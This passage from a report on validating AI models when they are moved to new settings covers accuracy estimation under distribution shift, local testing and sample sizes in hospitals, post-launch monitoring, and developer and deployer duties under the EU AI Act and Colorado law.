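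These guarantees depend on the diagram, and the researchers tested them only on simulated data and artificially altered images. If the analyst fails to mark a difference between the settings, the calculated worst case may be too low. Drawing the diagram also requires knowledge from both the developer and the deployer. Even a correct diagram may produce a range too wide to be useful. The definition in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025), which concerns the effects of actions, accepts any range narrower than 0 to 100%, so a range of 2% to 97% would qualify.

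### How a certified model fared after a change

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to a formal guarantee when the setting changes. They studied selective prediction, in which a model answers only when it seems reliable enough and otherwise abstains, for example by passing the case to a person. Using a fresh labelled sample, they certified that at least 90% of the model's answers were correct. The certificate applies only to the population that sample was drawn from.

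In one set of experiments, the model sorted requests by what the user wanted. Requests outside its scope made up 6.25% of the original pool. When the researchers raised that to 30%, the model's precision (the share of its answers that were correct) fell to 75.3%.

Reweighting with the exact change in the mix raised precision to 93.5%, above the 90% target, but the model answered only 45.5% of requests. In practice, a deployer would usually have to estimate the change. With an estimate, the model answered 68.7% of requests, but its precision was 86.7%, below the target.

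The researchers then left the inputs alone and turned some of the model's confident correct answers into errors, much as in the example of reversed answers. Reweighting cannot help here because the inputs are unchanged. At a 5% change, recertifying with new labels brought precision back to 91.3% but roughly halved the share of requests the model answered, to 51.7%. At 10%, the model failed certification in every run.

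They also tried monitoring, with labels for 5% of the traffic. The monitor detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. These were artificial changes to one dataset, and a deployer that labels more cases would notice sooner. Still, a developer that offers monitoring in place of a local test should say how large a change the monitoring would catch and how quickly, because the model keeps making decisions until the change is caught.

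### Estimating accuracy without labels

Researchers have developed many methods that estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled cases. Garg and colleagues proposed one of the simplest, which uses the model's confidence in each answer. The developer uses its own labelled test data to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of cases below the threshold equals the model's error rate. For example, if the model got 5% of cases wrong and 5% had a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. The deployer then measures the share of its own cases that fall below the threshold. If 12% do, the estimated error rate is 12%.

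On most of the datasets tested, this method missed the true accuracy by an average of 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points. The error rose to about 7 to 18 points when the new data contained unfamiliar kinds of a familiar category, as when a model that has learned to recognise dogs meets new breeds. Using the model's average confidence as the estimate was worse still in that situation, with errors of 22 to 30 points. New kinds of case are a common reason for deployers to worry, so the method is least reliable in a situation where they would especially need it.

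Other methods have similar weaknesses:

- **Agreement between models.** If two models trained in the same way agree on most new cases, both may be right. But *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can rise even when the predictions are consistently wrong.
- **Learned evaluators.** *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes training a second model on many labelled datasets to predict how accurate the first will be on a new one. This works if the new shift resembles the earlier ones. When Garg and colleagues fitted an existing method to familiar kinds of case and tried it on unfamiliar ones, the fitting cut its average miss from 24.4 points to 13.3, but their own method missed by 10.2 without any fitting.
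- **Reweighting and its relatives.** *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume that the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. In the example of reversed answers, they would all report an error of 5%.

Label-free methods may be better at choosing between models. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models by expected performance at a new hospital, for three moves between hospitals. The highest rank correlation with true performance was 0.943, which for six models means that only one adjacent pair was in the wrong order. A hospital could use such a ranking to shortlist models, but even the best one might not be good enough to use.

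### What a developer can honestly promise

With no data from the new setting, a developer can promise that a fixed version of its model made a stated share of errors on a stated set of cases. It can break the results down by age group, machine and other characteristics so that a deployer can reweight them, and list the groups it did not test. It can also make a conditional promise, for example that the error rate will stay below 8% if only the mix of ages changes. Such a promise is useful if the deployer can judge whether the condition is plausible.

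A developer that has tested its model at many sites can also report the range of results. That range is a reasonable forecast for a similar site, although it may be too wide to be useful, as it was for the COVID-19 model in the first section.

With unlabelled data from the deployer, the developer can promise to check whether the inputs resemble those it tested, reweight its test results, and report cases outside the tested range. It can also estimate accuracy, as long as it states the assumption behind the estimate. None of this proves whether the model will work, but a bad result is a good reason to delay deployment. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that anyone deploying a model first state how they assume the old and new settings are related, then check whether the data settle the question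 under that assumption, and collect labels if they do not.

Han and colleagues studied models that return a list of possible answers meant to include the right one at least 90% of the time. Even without labels from the new setting, a developer can always meet that target by having the model list every possible answer, but such a list is useless. Similarly, a supplier can make a contractual promise so weak that no result would break it.

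A developer who has labelled cases from the new setting can promise an error rate there, with a stated margin and level of confidence, without assuming anything about how the new setting differs from the old one. The cases must be a random sample of those the model will handle, and their labels must record the outcome the deployer cares about. The promise holds only while the setting stays as it was when the sample was taken.

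A model that does well on average can still fail badly on some categories. In one of Han and colleagues' tests, a model set up on clip art and then used on photographs included the right answer 98.1% of the time overall, but only 19.2% of the time for the worst of 65 categories. A deployer that cares about a particular group of patients therefore needs labelled cases from that group, which are expensive to collect if the group is rare.

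## What local test is enough, and who can run it?

A deployer can measure how well a bought model works in its own setting without access to the model's internals. It needs the model's scores, its own records and someone who can establish which scores were right. The strength of the evidence depends on the order of the deployer's steps and the number of cases it examines.

### The steps of a local test

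The deployer starts by writing down what the model is for, who will act on its output and what result would be good enough. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) recommends matching the measure to the purpose. A screening tool should be tested for sensitivity and the share of negative results that are correct, and a tool that supports treatment decisions should be tested for calibration. The deployer should fix the alarm threshold before scoring the test cases, because a tester who tries twenty thresholds and reports the best one makes the model look better than it is. A hospital that has to find its own threshold can choose it on one batch of cases and test it on another.

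The next step is to draw past cases, either every eligible case from a recent period or a random sample of them. The test should include blurred images and incomplete records, because the model will receive them in use. Each score must use only information that staff had before they made the decision. Otherwise the test will repeat the problem with Epic's first sepsis model, which could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already ordered antibiotics.

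Someone then has to label the outcomes, ideally without seeing the model's scores. Lee and colleagues reviewed 59 publications on models that predict lung and breathing problems around the time of surgery, and graded how each one determined which patients had the problem. The top grade went to definitions based on expert review, scans or explicit clinical criteria, and the lowest to those based on billing codes that nobody had checked. Of the 63 outcome definitions, 39 earned the top grade. Labelling can be the most expensive step. At three minutes an image, a radiologist would need 250 hours to label 5,000 X-rays.

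The deployer can now compare scores with outcomes, overall and for each site, machine and patient group that matters. To check calibration, it adds up the predicted risks and compares the total with the number of actual cases. If 5,000 patients have an average predicted risk of 4%, there should be about 200 cases. If only 100 occur, the predictions are on average twice as high as they should be. Buyers will often have no earlier calibration result for comparison, since only 26 of the 59 publications showed a calibration curve.

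If the model does well on past cases, the last test before use is a *silent trial*, in which it scores live cases but staff do not see the output. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys and the format of the images had changed. After they corrected for this, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two sets of silent-trial data. Unlike a hospital that had bought the model, the researchers were free to change it.

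A silent trial can also measure how often inputs arrive late or not at all, and how many patients fall outside the model's intended use. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends recording both. A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to alerts. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review that found no formal guidance on silent trials in healthcare, so a deployer has to decide how long the trial should last and what counts as a pass.

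After a poor result, the deployer can change the threshold, limit the model to the patients or machines it handles well, ask the developer for a repair, or refuse to use it. Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond One-Time Validation*, point out that a hospital may be able to stop using a medical device but cannot retrain it alone. Only the manufacturer has the technical access needed for retraining, which may also affect the device's regulatory approval. Three of the four authors work for a device maker, but they are surely right on this point.

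### How many cases are enough

The number of cases a test needs is simplest to calculate when the model makes no mistakes. A test of 59 cases without a failure supports a failure rate below 5% at 95% confidence. A model with a failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of getting through *n* cases without a failure, and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048, so a model that fails 5% of the time or more would get through all 59 less than 5% of the time. Supporting a rate below 1% takes 299 cases without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

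This test can reject good models. A model with a true failure rate of 2%, well inside the 5% limit, would pass all 59 cases only 30% of the time. A deployer can allow for some failures by testing more cases. One failure in 93 cases supports the same claim, as do two in 124. The deployer has to set the number of cases and allowed failures in advance, because a tester who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will eventually pass some bad models.

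The 59 cases must also be ones where the failure that matters could occur. If that failure is missing a sick patient, only sick patients count. When 2% of people have the condition, finding 59 of them takes many records.

| What the deployer wants to show | Sick patients needed | Records needed at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% missed (none missed in the test) | 59 | 2,950 |
| Fewer than 5% missed (one missed in the test) | 93 | 4,650 |
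| Sensitivity to within about 8 points, if it is near 80% | 100 | 5,000 |
| Fewer than 1% missed (none missed in the test) | 299 | 14,950 |

On average, 5,000 records would include 100 sick patients. To get 100 sick patients from a group that makes up a tenth of all patients, the deployer would need about 50,000 records. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year would take two and a half years to collect 5,000 records and 25 years to collect 50,000. After 25 years, the oldest records would no longer describe the current setting.

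For models that give a risk rather than a yes or no, a common rule of thumb asks for at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, proposed calculating the number for each measure separately and using the largest. One measure is the ratio of observed to expected cases. If φ is the share of people with the outcome and SE is the standard error the tester will accept for the logarithm of that ratio, the number of records is:

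n = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

Suppose the tester wants a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.25 when the true ratio of observed to expected events is 1. The standard error of the log ratio must then be ln(1.25)/1.96, or about 0.114. If 2% of patients have the event (φ = 0.02), the test needs about 3,800 patients. Checking that the predictions are right for both low-risk and high-risk patients often takes more patients.

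Even a test on 5,000 records gives only a rough estimate of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. If 100 of those records come from sick patients, a measured AUC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.05. About half the radiology algorithms in the review by Yu, Mohajer and Eng lost at least that much on outside data, so a test of this size could miss a common drop in performance.

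Rejecting a bad model takes far fewer cases than approving a good one. If a developer is right that its model misses 5% of sick patients, the chance that it misses five or more of the first 20 is about 1 in 400. Even a small hospital can therefore run a useful check, provided it treats no misses among 20 sick patients as weak evidence that the model works.

### Should local tests replace external validation?

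Youssef and colleagues argue that testing a model's accuracy elsewhere gives a hospital little evidence of whether the model will be useful there. Such external validation has become the usual final test before use, because few researchers go on to study whether a model helps once staff rely on it. But many models depend on how a hospital works as well as on its patients' biology. If a model that predicts readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how that was possible. Staff at different hospitals also respond differently to the same score, which affects how useful the model is.

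One proposal is for each hospital to test the model on its own past data, run it silently (without using its output in care), fine-tune it on the results and then keep retesting it. Software teams already manage machine-learning systems this way. But a deployer that cannot retrain the model itself needs the developer's help to fine-tune it.

Other researchers want both local and external tests. Hellmeier and colleagues would still require a model to pass at least one external test before regulators certify it, followed by local tests. Lee and colleagues think external validation matters when a developer intends a model for many hospitals, but that local tests may matter more to a single hospital.

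Keeping both the external test and local tests is the better policy. One external test can eliminate a bad model before hundreds of hospitals each spend time on it. Separate local tests would also pass some bad models by chance. A test at 95% confidence can pass an inadequate model up to one time in 20, so if 200 hospitals each tested the same one, as many as ten might approve it. Hospitals that compared results would be much less likely to approve it.

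Many hospitals also lack the staff. In Health Education England's *Local validation* (2023), people interviewed about AI in the National Health Service doubted that every site could sustain its own testing and warned that clinicians might not welcome the extra work. They suggested giving the testing to local specialists, such as clinical scientists, or to central bodies. *Adoption of artificial intelligence in breast imaging* (2021) proposes designated test centres that apply national standards. A centre would still need to test the model on each hospital's own data, because a test on other data would only be another external validation.

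### Who tests now, and what it costs

Most American hospitals that use predictive models say they test them on local data. The main evidence is a 2024 survey of hospital executives, which Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. Among hospitals using such models, 82% had checked the accuracy of at least some of them, and 71% had checked all or most, up from 63% a year earlier. The table shows the share of hospitals that did each check on all or most of their models.

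| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users of predictive models | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |

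Belonging to a health system makes a much bigger difference than size. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals checking accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system members but fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. The gap in testing on a hospital's own patients may be smaller than it looks, because the survey asked about tests on data from "your hospital or health system". A small hospital could have answered yes because its parent system had tested the model on patients in another city.

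The survey does not separate models that hospitals bought from models they built. About half of the hospitals using predictive models had built some themselves, compared with 23% of independent hospitals, so the 41% for independents may be the better guide to how often buyers test. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey to count how many of the three checks each hospital did on most or all of its models. About 47% did all three and 33% did none. Of those that did none, 28% were already using generative AI, which produces text such as clinical notes.

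Wealth matters too, although the evidence is a year older. A University of Minnesota School of Public Health study of the 2023 survey found that hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to test for bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals fall short evaluating AI biases, study suggests*. The study also found more testing at better-funded hospitals that built their own models than at those using outside developers' models. The hospitals that rely most on developers' claims therefore seem to be among the least likely to check them.

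A smaller survey of 25 executives covered bought tools specifically. UPMC, a health system based in Pittsburgh, and the firm KLAS Research reported in August 2026 that 92% of the health systems they surveyed evaluate such tools before use, although only 44% have a dedicated environment for testing. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that the evaluation methods ranged from formal test cases to limited pilots. UPMC has an interest in the subject because it has its own platform for testing other companies' models.

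Demand for testing is growing fast. In 2025, 77% of US hospitals used generative AI, and 85% of those used third-party products (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Hospitals with any AI used it for about nine purposes on average.

There are few figures on what testing costs. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, who helped propose recurring local validation, told reporters that auditing two models for reliability and fairness took 115 staff hours over eight to ten months, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. At that rate, a first round of audits for nine uses would take about 520 hours, or three months of one person's full-time work. Stanford can staff that work, but a rural hospital may not employ anyone who could do it. Taylor (2026),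 in *AI use is growing in healthcare*, reports an Oklahoma researcher's call for investment in hospitals that lack the money to evaluate AI.

*Machine Learning in Health Care* (2019) puts the cost of a tool for predicting dialysis much higher, at $220,000. That figure covered developing the tool and connecting it to the hospital's systems as well as validating it, so a buyer's test should cost much less.

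Michigan Medicine and Mass General Brigham have both measured the accuracy of sepsis models. Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, was therefore too pessimistic about measuring accuracy when he said he did not believe any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. His doubt is more plausible if it is about monitoring every model year after year.

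### Watching a model after launch

A model can pass every test and later get worse. At the University of Pennsylvania, an algorithm that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die prompts doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes. A routine check showed that it had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the coronavirus pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the study of this decline, told KFF Health News that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt that conversation. He also said that many institutions do not routinely monitor their products.

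Hellmeier and colleagues propose repeating validation at set intervals, after events such as a safety incident or a change of equipment, and whenever continuous monitoring detects a shift. Retests should be more frequent soon after launch. A new version of the model should also trigger a retest. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) recommends that hospitals approve each update against criteria set in advance and remain able to return to the old version. It also warns that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse at one hospital or on one generation of device.

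Monitoring is slow when the condition is rare. Suppose a model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. A hospital needs about 109 patients with the condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it sees 1,000 patients a month and 2% have the condition, reaching that number takes about five and a half months, plus the time it takes to learn each outcome.

### When the model changes the outcomes

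Monitoring is also harder if the model works as intended. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without treatment, 30 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 18 of the other 900. Staff treat everyone the model flags, and the treatment prevents half of the 30 cases.

| | Silent trial | Staff act on alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
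| Other patients who deteriorate | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Alarms that look correct | 30% | 15% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 30 of 48 (63%) | 15 of 33 (45%) |

Both measures of accuracy have fallen sharply, even though the model has not changed and 15 patients have been spared. A hospital that mistook this for drift might lower the predicted risks to match the new outcomes. Some of the same patients would then fall below the alarm threshold and go untreated, and more of them would deteriorate.

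The opposite error is more dangerous. If doctors withhold intensive treatment from patients whom a model gives little chance of survival, some who could have lived will die, and their deaths will make the model look accurate.

A silent trial avoids both problems because nobody acts on the scores, so a deployer should keep its results as a baseline. After launch, checking whether patients do better with the model than without it is more useful than checking whether its predictions came true. *AI as an intervention* (2025) argues for judging models this way, ideally through randomised trials, though it acknowledges that these are expensive. None of the 59 publications that Lee and colleagues reviewed had measured how putting a model into use affected clinical decisions or patients' outcomes.

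A hospital system that cannot afford a full trial could introduce the model on a few wards at a time, in random order, and compare them with the wards still waiting. It could also withhold alerts for a small random share of patients, but that is hard to justify once staff have good reason to think the alerts save lives.

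## What do general AI laws require of developers and deployers?

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed general law on this question. It requires the developer of a "high-risk" system to show that the system suits its intended setting, and the deployer to follow the developer's instructions and monitor the results. It does not expressly require anyone to test the system at the deployer's site before it is used there.

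High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first covers a list of uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives sorting CVs, scoring exams and credit scoring as examples. The second covers AI in products that need outside approval under EU safety law, including many medical devices.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, six days before the first were due to start. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to products. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system on the market before 2 August 2026 comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems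 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### What the developer must show

Article 10(4) of the Act comes closest to requiring proof that a model suits a new setting. The data used to train and test a high-risk system must take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the developer intends people to use it, as far as the intended purpose requires. Under Article 42(1), a system trained and tested on data reflecting that setting is presumed to meet this requirement.

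The presumption covers only the choice of data. A developer could collect data from the right hospitals and still produce a poor model, as happened with the network that learned to recognise Mount Sinai's X-rays instead of pneumonia.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, but the Act sets no figures. A developer that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers how developers manage quality. The others are still in preparation.

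The developer must pass some of its evidence on to the deployer. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must include:

- the system's intended purpose;
- the accuracy that the developer measured and that users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it;
- where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people;
- where appropriate, what input data the system needs, or other relevant information about the training and test data.

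This is more than many buyers get today. But "where appropriate" gives the developer some discretion, and the Act does not specify how much detail must accompany an accuracy figure. Epic, for example, might not have had to explain how the tests of its first sepsis model determined when sepsis began, which was the detail its customers most needed.

All these duties depend on the intended purpose, which the developer writes itself. The Act defines it as the use the developer intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A developer that claims its mammography product works on every make of machine has more to show than one that makes the claim only for Siemens machines. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), calls how broadly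 to define the purpose a strategic choice. The wider the developer makes its first assessment, the fewer later changes will require a new one, and the less often a customer will have to carry one out. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the paper's series, though Schnurr is solely responsible for the paper's content.

### What the deployer must do

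Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to the instructions and to have competent people oversee it. If the deployer controls the input data, it must also make sure the data are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose.

The deployer's duty on input data is fairly narrow. A bank chooses which fields to fill in and which records to connect, but not who applies for a loan, so it can hardly be at fault if its applicants are older than the developer's. The Act also requires the data to suit the intended purpose, not to match the training data, which the deployer may never have seen. If the instructions allow Philips machines, a clinic that submits clear Philips images has probably complied with Article 26, even if the training data included few such images.

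The deployer must then monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, report to the developer. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend use. These duties begin once the system is in use. The deployer may run a silent trial first, but Article 26 does not require one.

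Article 27 requires some deployers to assess, before first use, how a listed high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft template for the assessment in November 2026 and invited comments until 15 January 2027. Deployers must identify who will be affected and what specific harm they might suffer, based partly on the information in the developer's instructions. But they do not have to measure accuracy on their own cases, so a council could complete the assessment conscientiously without knowing how often the system is wrong about its residents.

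### When a deployer becomes the provider

"Provider" is the Act's term for the developer, but it is a legal role that can pass to somebody else. The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which has the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways in which a deployer can take it on:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract may allocate the duties differently in this case.
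- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The deployer then has all the provider's duties, and the original developer is no longer the provider of that system. These duties include a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market or into use. For most of the listed uses, providers carry out the assessment themselves.

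A company that cannot inspect or retrain a model would find these duties very hard to meet alone, so Article 25(2) requires the original developer to help. Schnurr complained in June 2026 that nobody had settled how much help the developer owed, and the July amendment partly addresses this. Where relevant, the developer must now supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted technical access, "including for testing and validation". The developer can still protect its trade secrets, and the article does not specify who pays for the help.

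Any careful buyer would want these things before signing, but under Article 25 only a company that has become the provider can demand them. The original developer owes even that company no such help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An ordinary deployer gets the instructions for use, and anything more has to come from its contract or from other law.

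Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts. If a recruitment-software firm builds its product on another company's language model, the two must specify what information, capabilities, technical access and other help the firm will receive so that it can comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The employer that buys the finished product is not a party to this agreement, and Article 25 does not require the firm to sign a similar one with the employer.

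Schnurr points out that the Act doesn't seem to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original developer. A developer could therefore stop being the legal provider of a customer's system without either company knowing, and the customer would have taken on duties it isn't meeting.

### A hiring tool in a new country

Suppose a company uses applications from Germany to develop a tool that ranks applicants for shop jobs, and a retailer wants to use it in Portugal. What the law requires of each company depends on how the developer described the tool.

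If the instructions cover the whole EU, Portugal is part of the intended purpose and the retailer remains an ordinary deployer. The developer should have taken Portuguese conditions into account in its data. It could not rely on the presumption in Article 42(1) for Portugal, because its data reflect only Germany. But the retailer might not find out that the data are limited to Germany, because the instructions have to describe the training data only where appropriate.

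If the instructions limit the tool to Germany, the retailer breaks Article 26 by using it in Portugal. It is less clear whether the retailer also becomes the provider. The rule on changed purposes does not apply, because it covers only systems that were not already high-risk, and hiring tools are high-risk. The remaining question is whether the retailer has made a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the first conformity assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

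A new country could meet that definition, because the intended purpose includes the context of use. But the retailer has not changed the software and still uses it to rank applicants for shop jobs. Schnurr thinks a shift from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial. He finds it ambiguous when a deployer extends a system within a single listed use, such as when a retailer starts with entry-level jobs and then applies the tool to every job it advertises. A move to Portugal seems similarly ambiguous. It could change both who applies and what a given qualification means, so the retailer needs a local test however lawyers settle the question.

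### The same tool for a new purpose

Changing an AI tool's purpose can make a deployer its provider. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking outside applicants, then uses it to evaluate its own employees for promotion. The personnel department feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, which the developer never used for training or validation, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the first conformity assessment did not anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. In that case, the retailer becomes the provider and needs a new assessment, although under the EU's general guidance on product rules it need not repeat tests on anything the changes did not affect.

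The retailer could then demand the developer's documents and access for testing. The developer probably could not rely on the exception, because it covers systems "not to be changed into" high-risk ones, and this one was high-risk from the start. Even with that help, the retailer would be vouching for a model it didn't build. It would usually do better to ask the developer to extend the intended purpose, or to leave promotions to its managers.

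### Updates and local adjustments

A deployer may not think of some ordinary changes as modifications. Schnurr's examples include retraining a hiring tool on the past year's applications, lowering the shortlist cut-off in the settings the developer provides, and a developer update that replaces the underlying language model. He argues that any of these could alter the system's risks, and that whether they count as modifications depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated. For systems that keep learning in use, Article 43(4) expressly exempts changes that the developer determined in advance and documented.

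Changing the cut-off is the most awkward of these examples, because it is often the only repair a deployer can make itself. Such a change lowered the recall rates of Google's mammography model at the London screening services. If it could also make the deployer the provider, the deployer would be taking a legal risk. The deployer can reduce that risk by asking the developer, before buying, to include a range of cut-offs in the conformity assessment.

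A system can also stop working properly because another one changes. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different companies. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a later one uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first company then recalibrates its model on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A "high-risk" score now describes a different group of patients, so the ward system may be receiving inputs outside the range it was validated on. The first company has made a planned improvement, the second has changed nothing, and perhaps nobody has made a substantial modification. Only the hospital can see all four systems.

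Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rules on substantial modification so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. To prevent abuse, he suggests that the EU consider checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, though he acknowledges that this would create extra work. A deployer would benefit more from a short test after each update than from a legal review every few years.

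*Article 96*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on both Article 25 and substantial modification. The Commission was still preparing the Article 25 guidelines in May 2026, and neither set seems to have appeared by the end of November 2026.

### General-purpose models

A general-purpose system such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot can summarise a contract, write a poem or rank job applicants, and the deployer decides what to use it for. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) concludes that the user therefore defines the system's intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties if the use is high-risk.

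The EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the developer writes and advertises, and the Commission's draft guidelines on classification follow that definition. If a developer presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. The system is then high-risk from the start, and the developer is its provider. Excluding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the developer's examples or marketing promote them. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the developer's materials.

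Together with Article 25, the draft leads to the following results for a company that uses such a system to rank job applicants.

| How the developer presents the system | Who is the provider | What the developer owes the company |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for almost anything, with no clear exclusions | The developer | Instructions for use, based on a system that meets the high-risk requirements |
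| Terms of service exclude hiring, but advertisements show it | The developer | The same |
| All materials clearly exclude hiring | The company | No help under Article 25(2), and perhaps some under Article 25(4) |

Under the rule in the last row, developers have a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses, because a clear exclusion can both pass the provider's duties to the customer and remove the developer's duty to help with them. This is fair to a developer that doesn't want its system used for hiring, since the customer has ignored a plain warning. It would be much less fair if the developer's salespeople were trying to sell the system to personnel departments, so it matters that the Commission insists on consistent materials. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding.

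Schnurr notes that Article 25(4), on written agreements with suppliers, has no exception for developers that exclude high-risk uses, so it is unclear whether such a developer would still have to help a company that builds its system into a hiring tool. Article 53 separately requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them information about the models' capabilities and limitations, but that information cannot establish how well a model ranks applicants for a particular employer.

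It is also unclear when everyday use becomes high-risk. Schnurr describes a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its staff. Personnel staff rank applicants themselves, but some ask the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. If this use changes the system's purpose, a great many employers would become providers of high-risk systems. If it does not, summaries that regularly leave out foreign qualifications could influence hiring without anyone having had to test the assistant.

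Fine-tuning a general-purpose model (training it a little further) rarely makes a company the model's provider. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at roughly a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the company cannot find out how much was used, the threshold is a third of a fixed figure. Slaughter and May, another law firm, reports that few modifications should reach the threshold. This test applies only to the model, so a company that uses the model for hiring can become the provider of a high-risk system without any fine-tuning.

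### Colorado's retreat

In the United States, Colorado passed a law in 2024 that separated developers from deployers in a similar way, but repealed it before it took effect. It would have required both to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. Deployers would also have had to carry out annual impact assessments that included the metrics they used to evaluate the system's performance. A deployer with no figures of its own would have had to explain their absence, although the law did not quite require local testing.

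Colorado's governor signed a narrower replacement for the state's AI Act, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The law applies when automated tools materially influence "consequential" decisions about consumers.

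ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the state's new law drops the earlier act's duty of care and annual assessments. Developers must give deployers technical documentation, according to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Deployers must tell people in advance that they use an AI tool covered by the law, notify anyone who receives an adverse decision, and offer a human review on request, according to an article on Mondaq. The state's attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation.

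These rights may help a person who has received a wrong decision from the tool. They are less likely to reveal that the tool errs twice as often for one group as for another, because each person sees only their own decision. To find such a pattern, a reviewer would have to collect many complaints and compare them with the cases in which nobody complained.

The new law gives both parties some reason to test. Lowenstein Sandler reports that developers and deployers can each be liable for unlawful discrimination according to their relative fault, and that a contract cannot shield either from liability for its own violations. But this part of the law concerns discrimination, so a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone would not break it.

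### Who must show that it works at this site?

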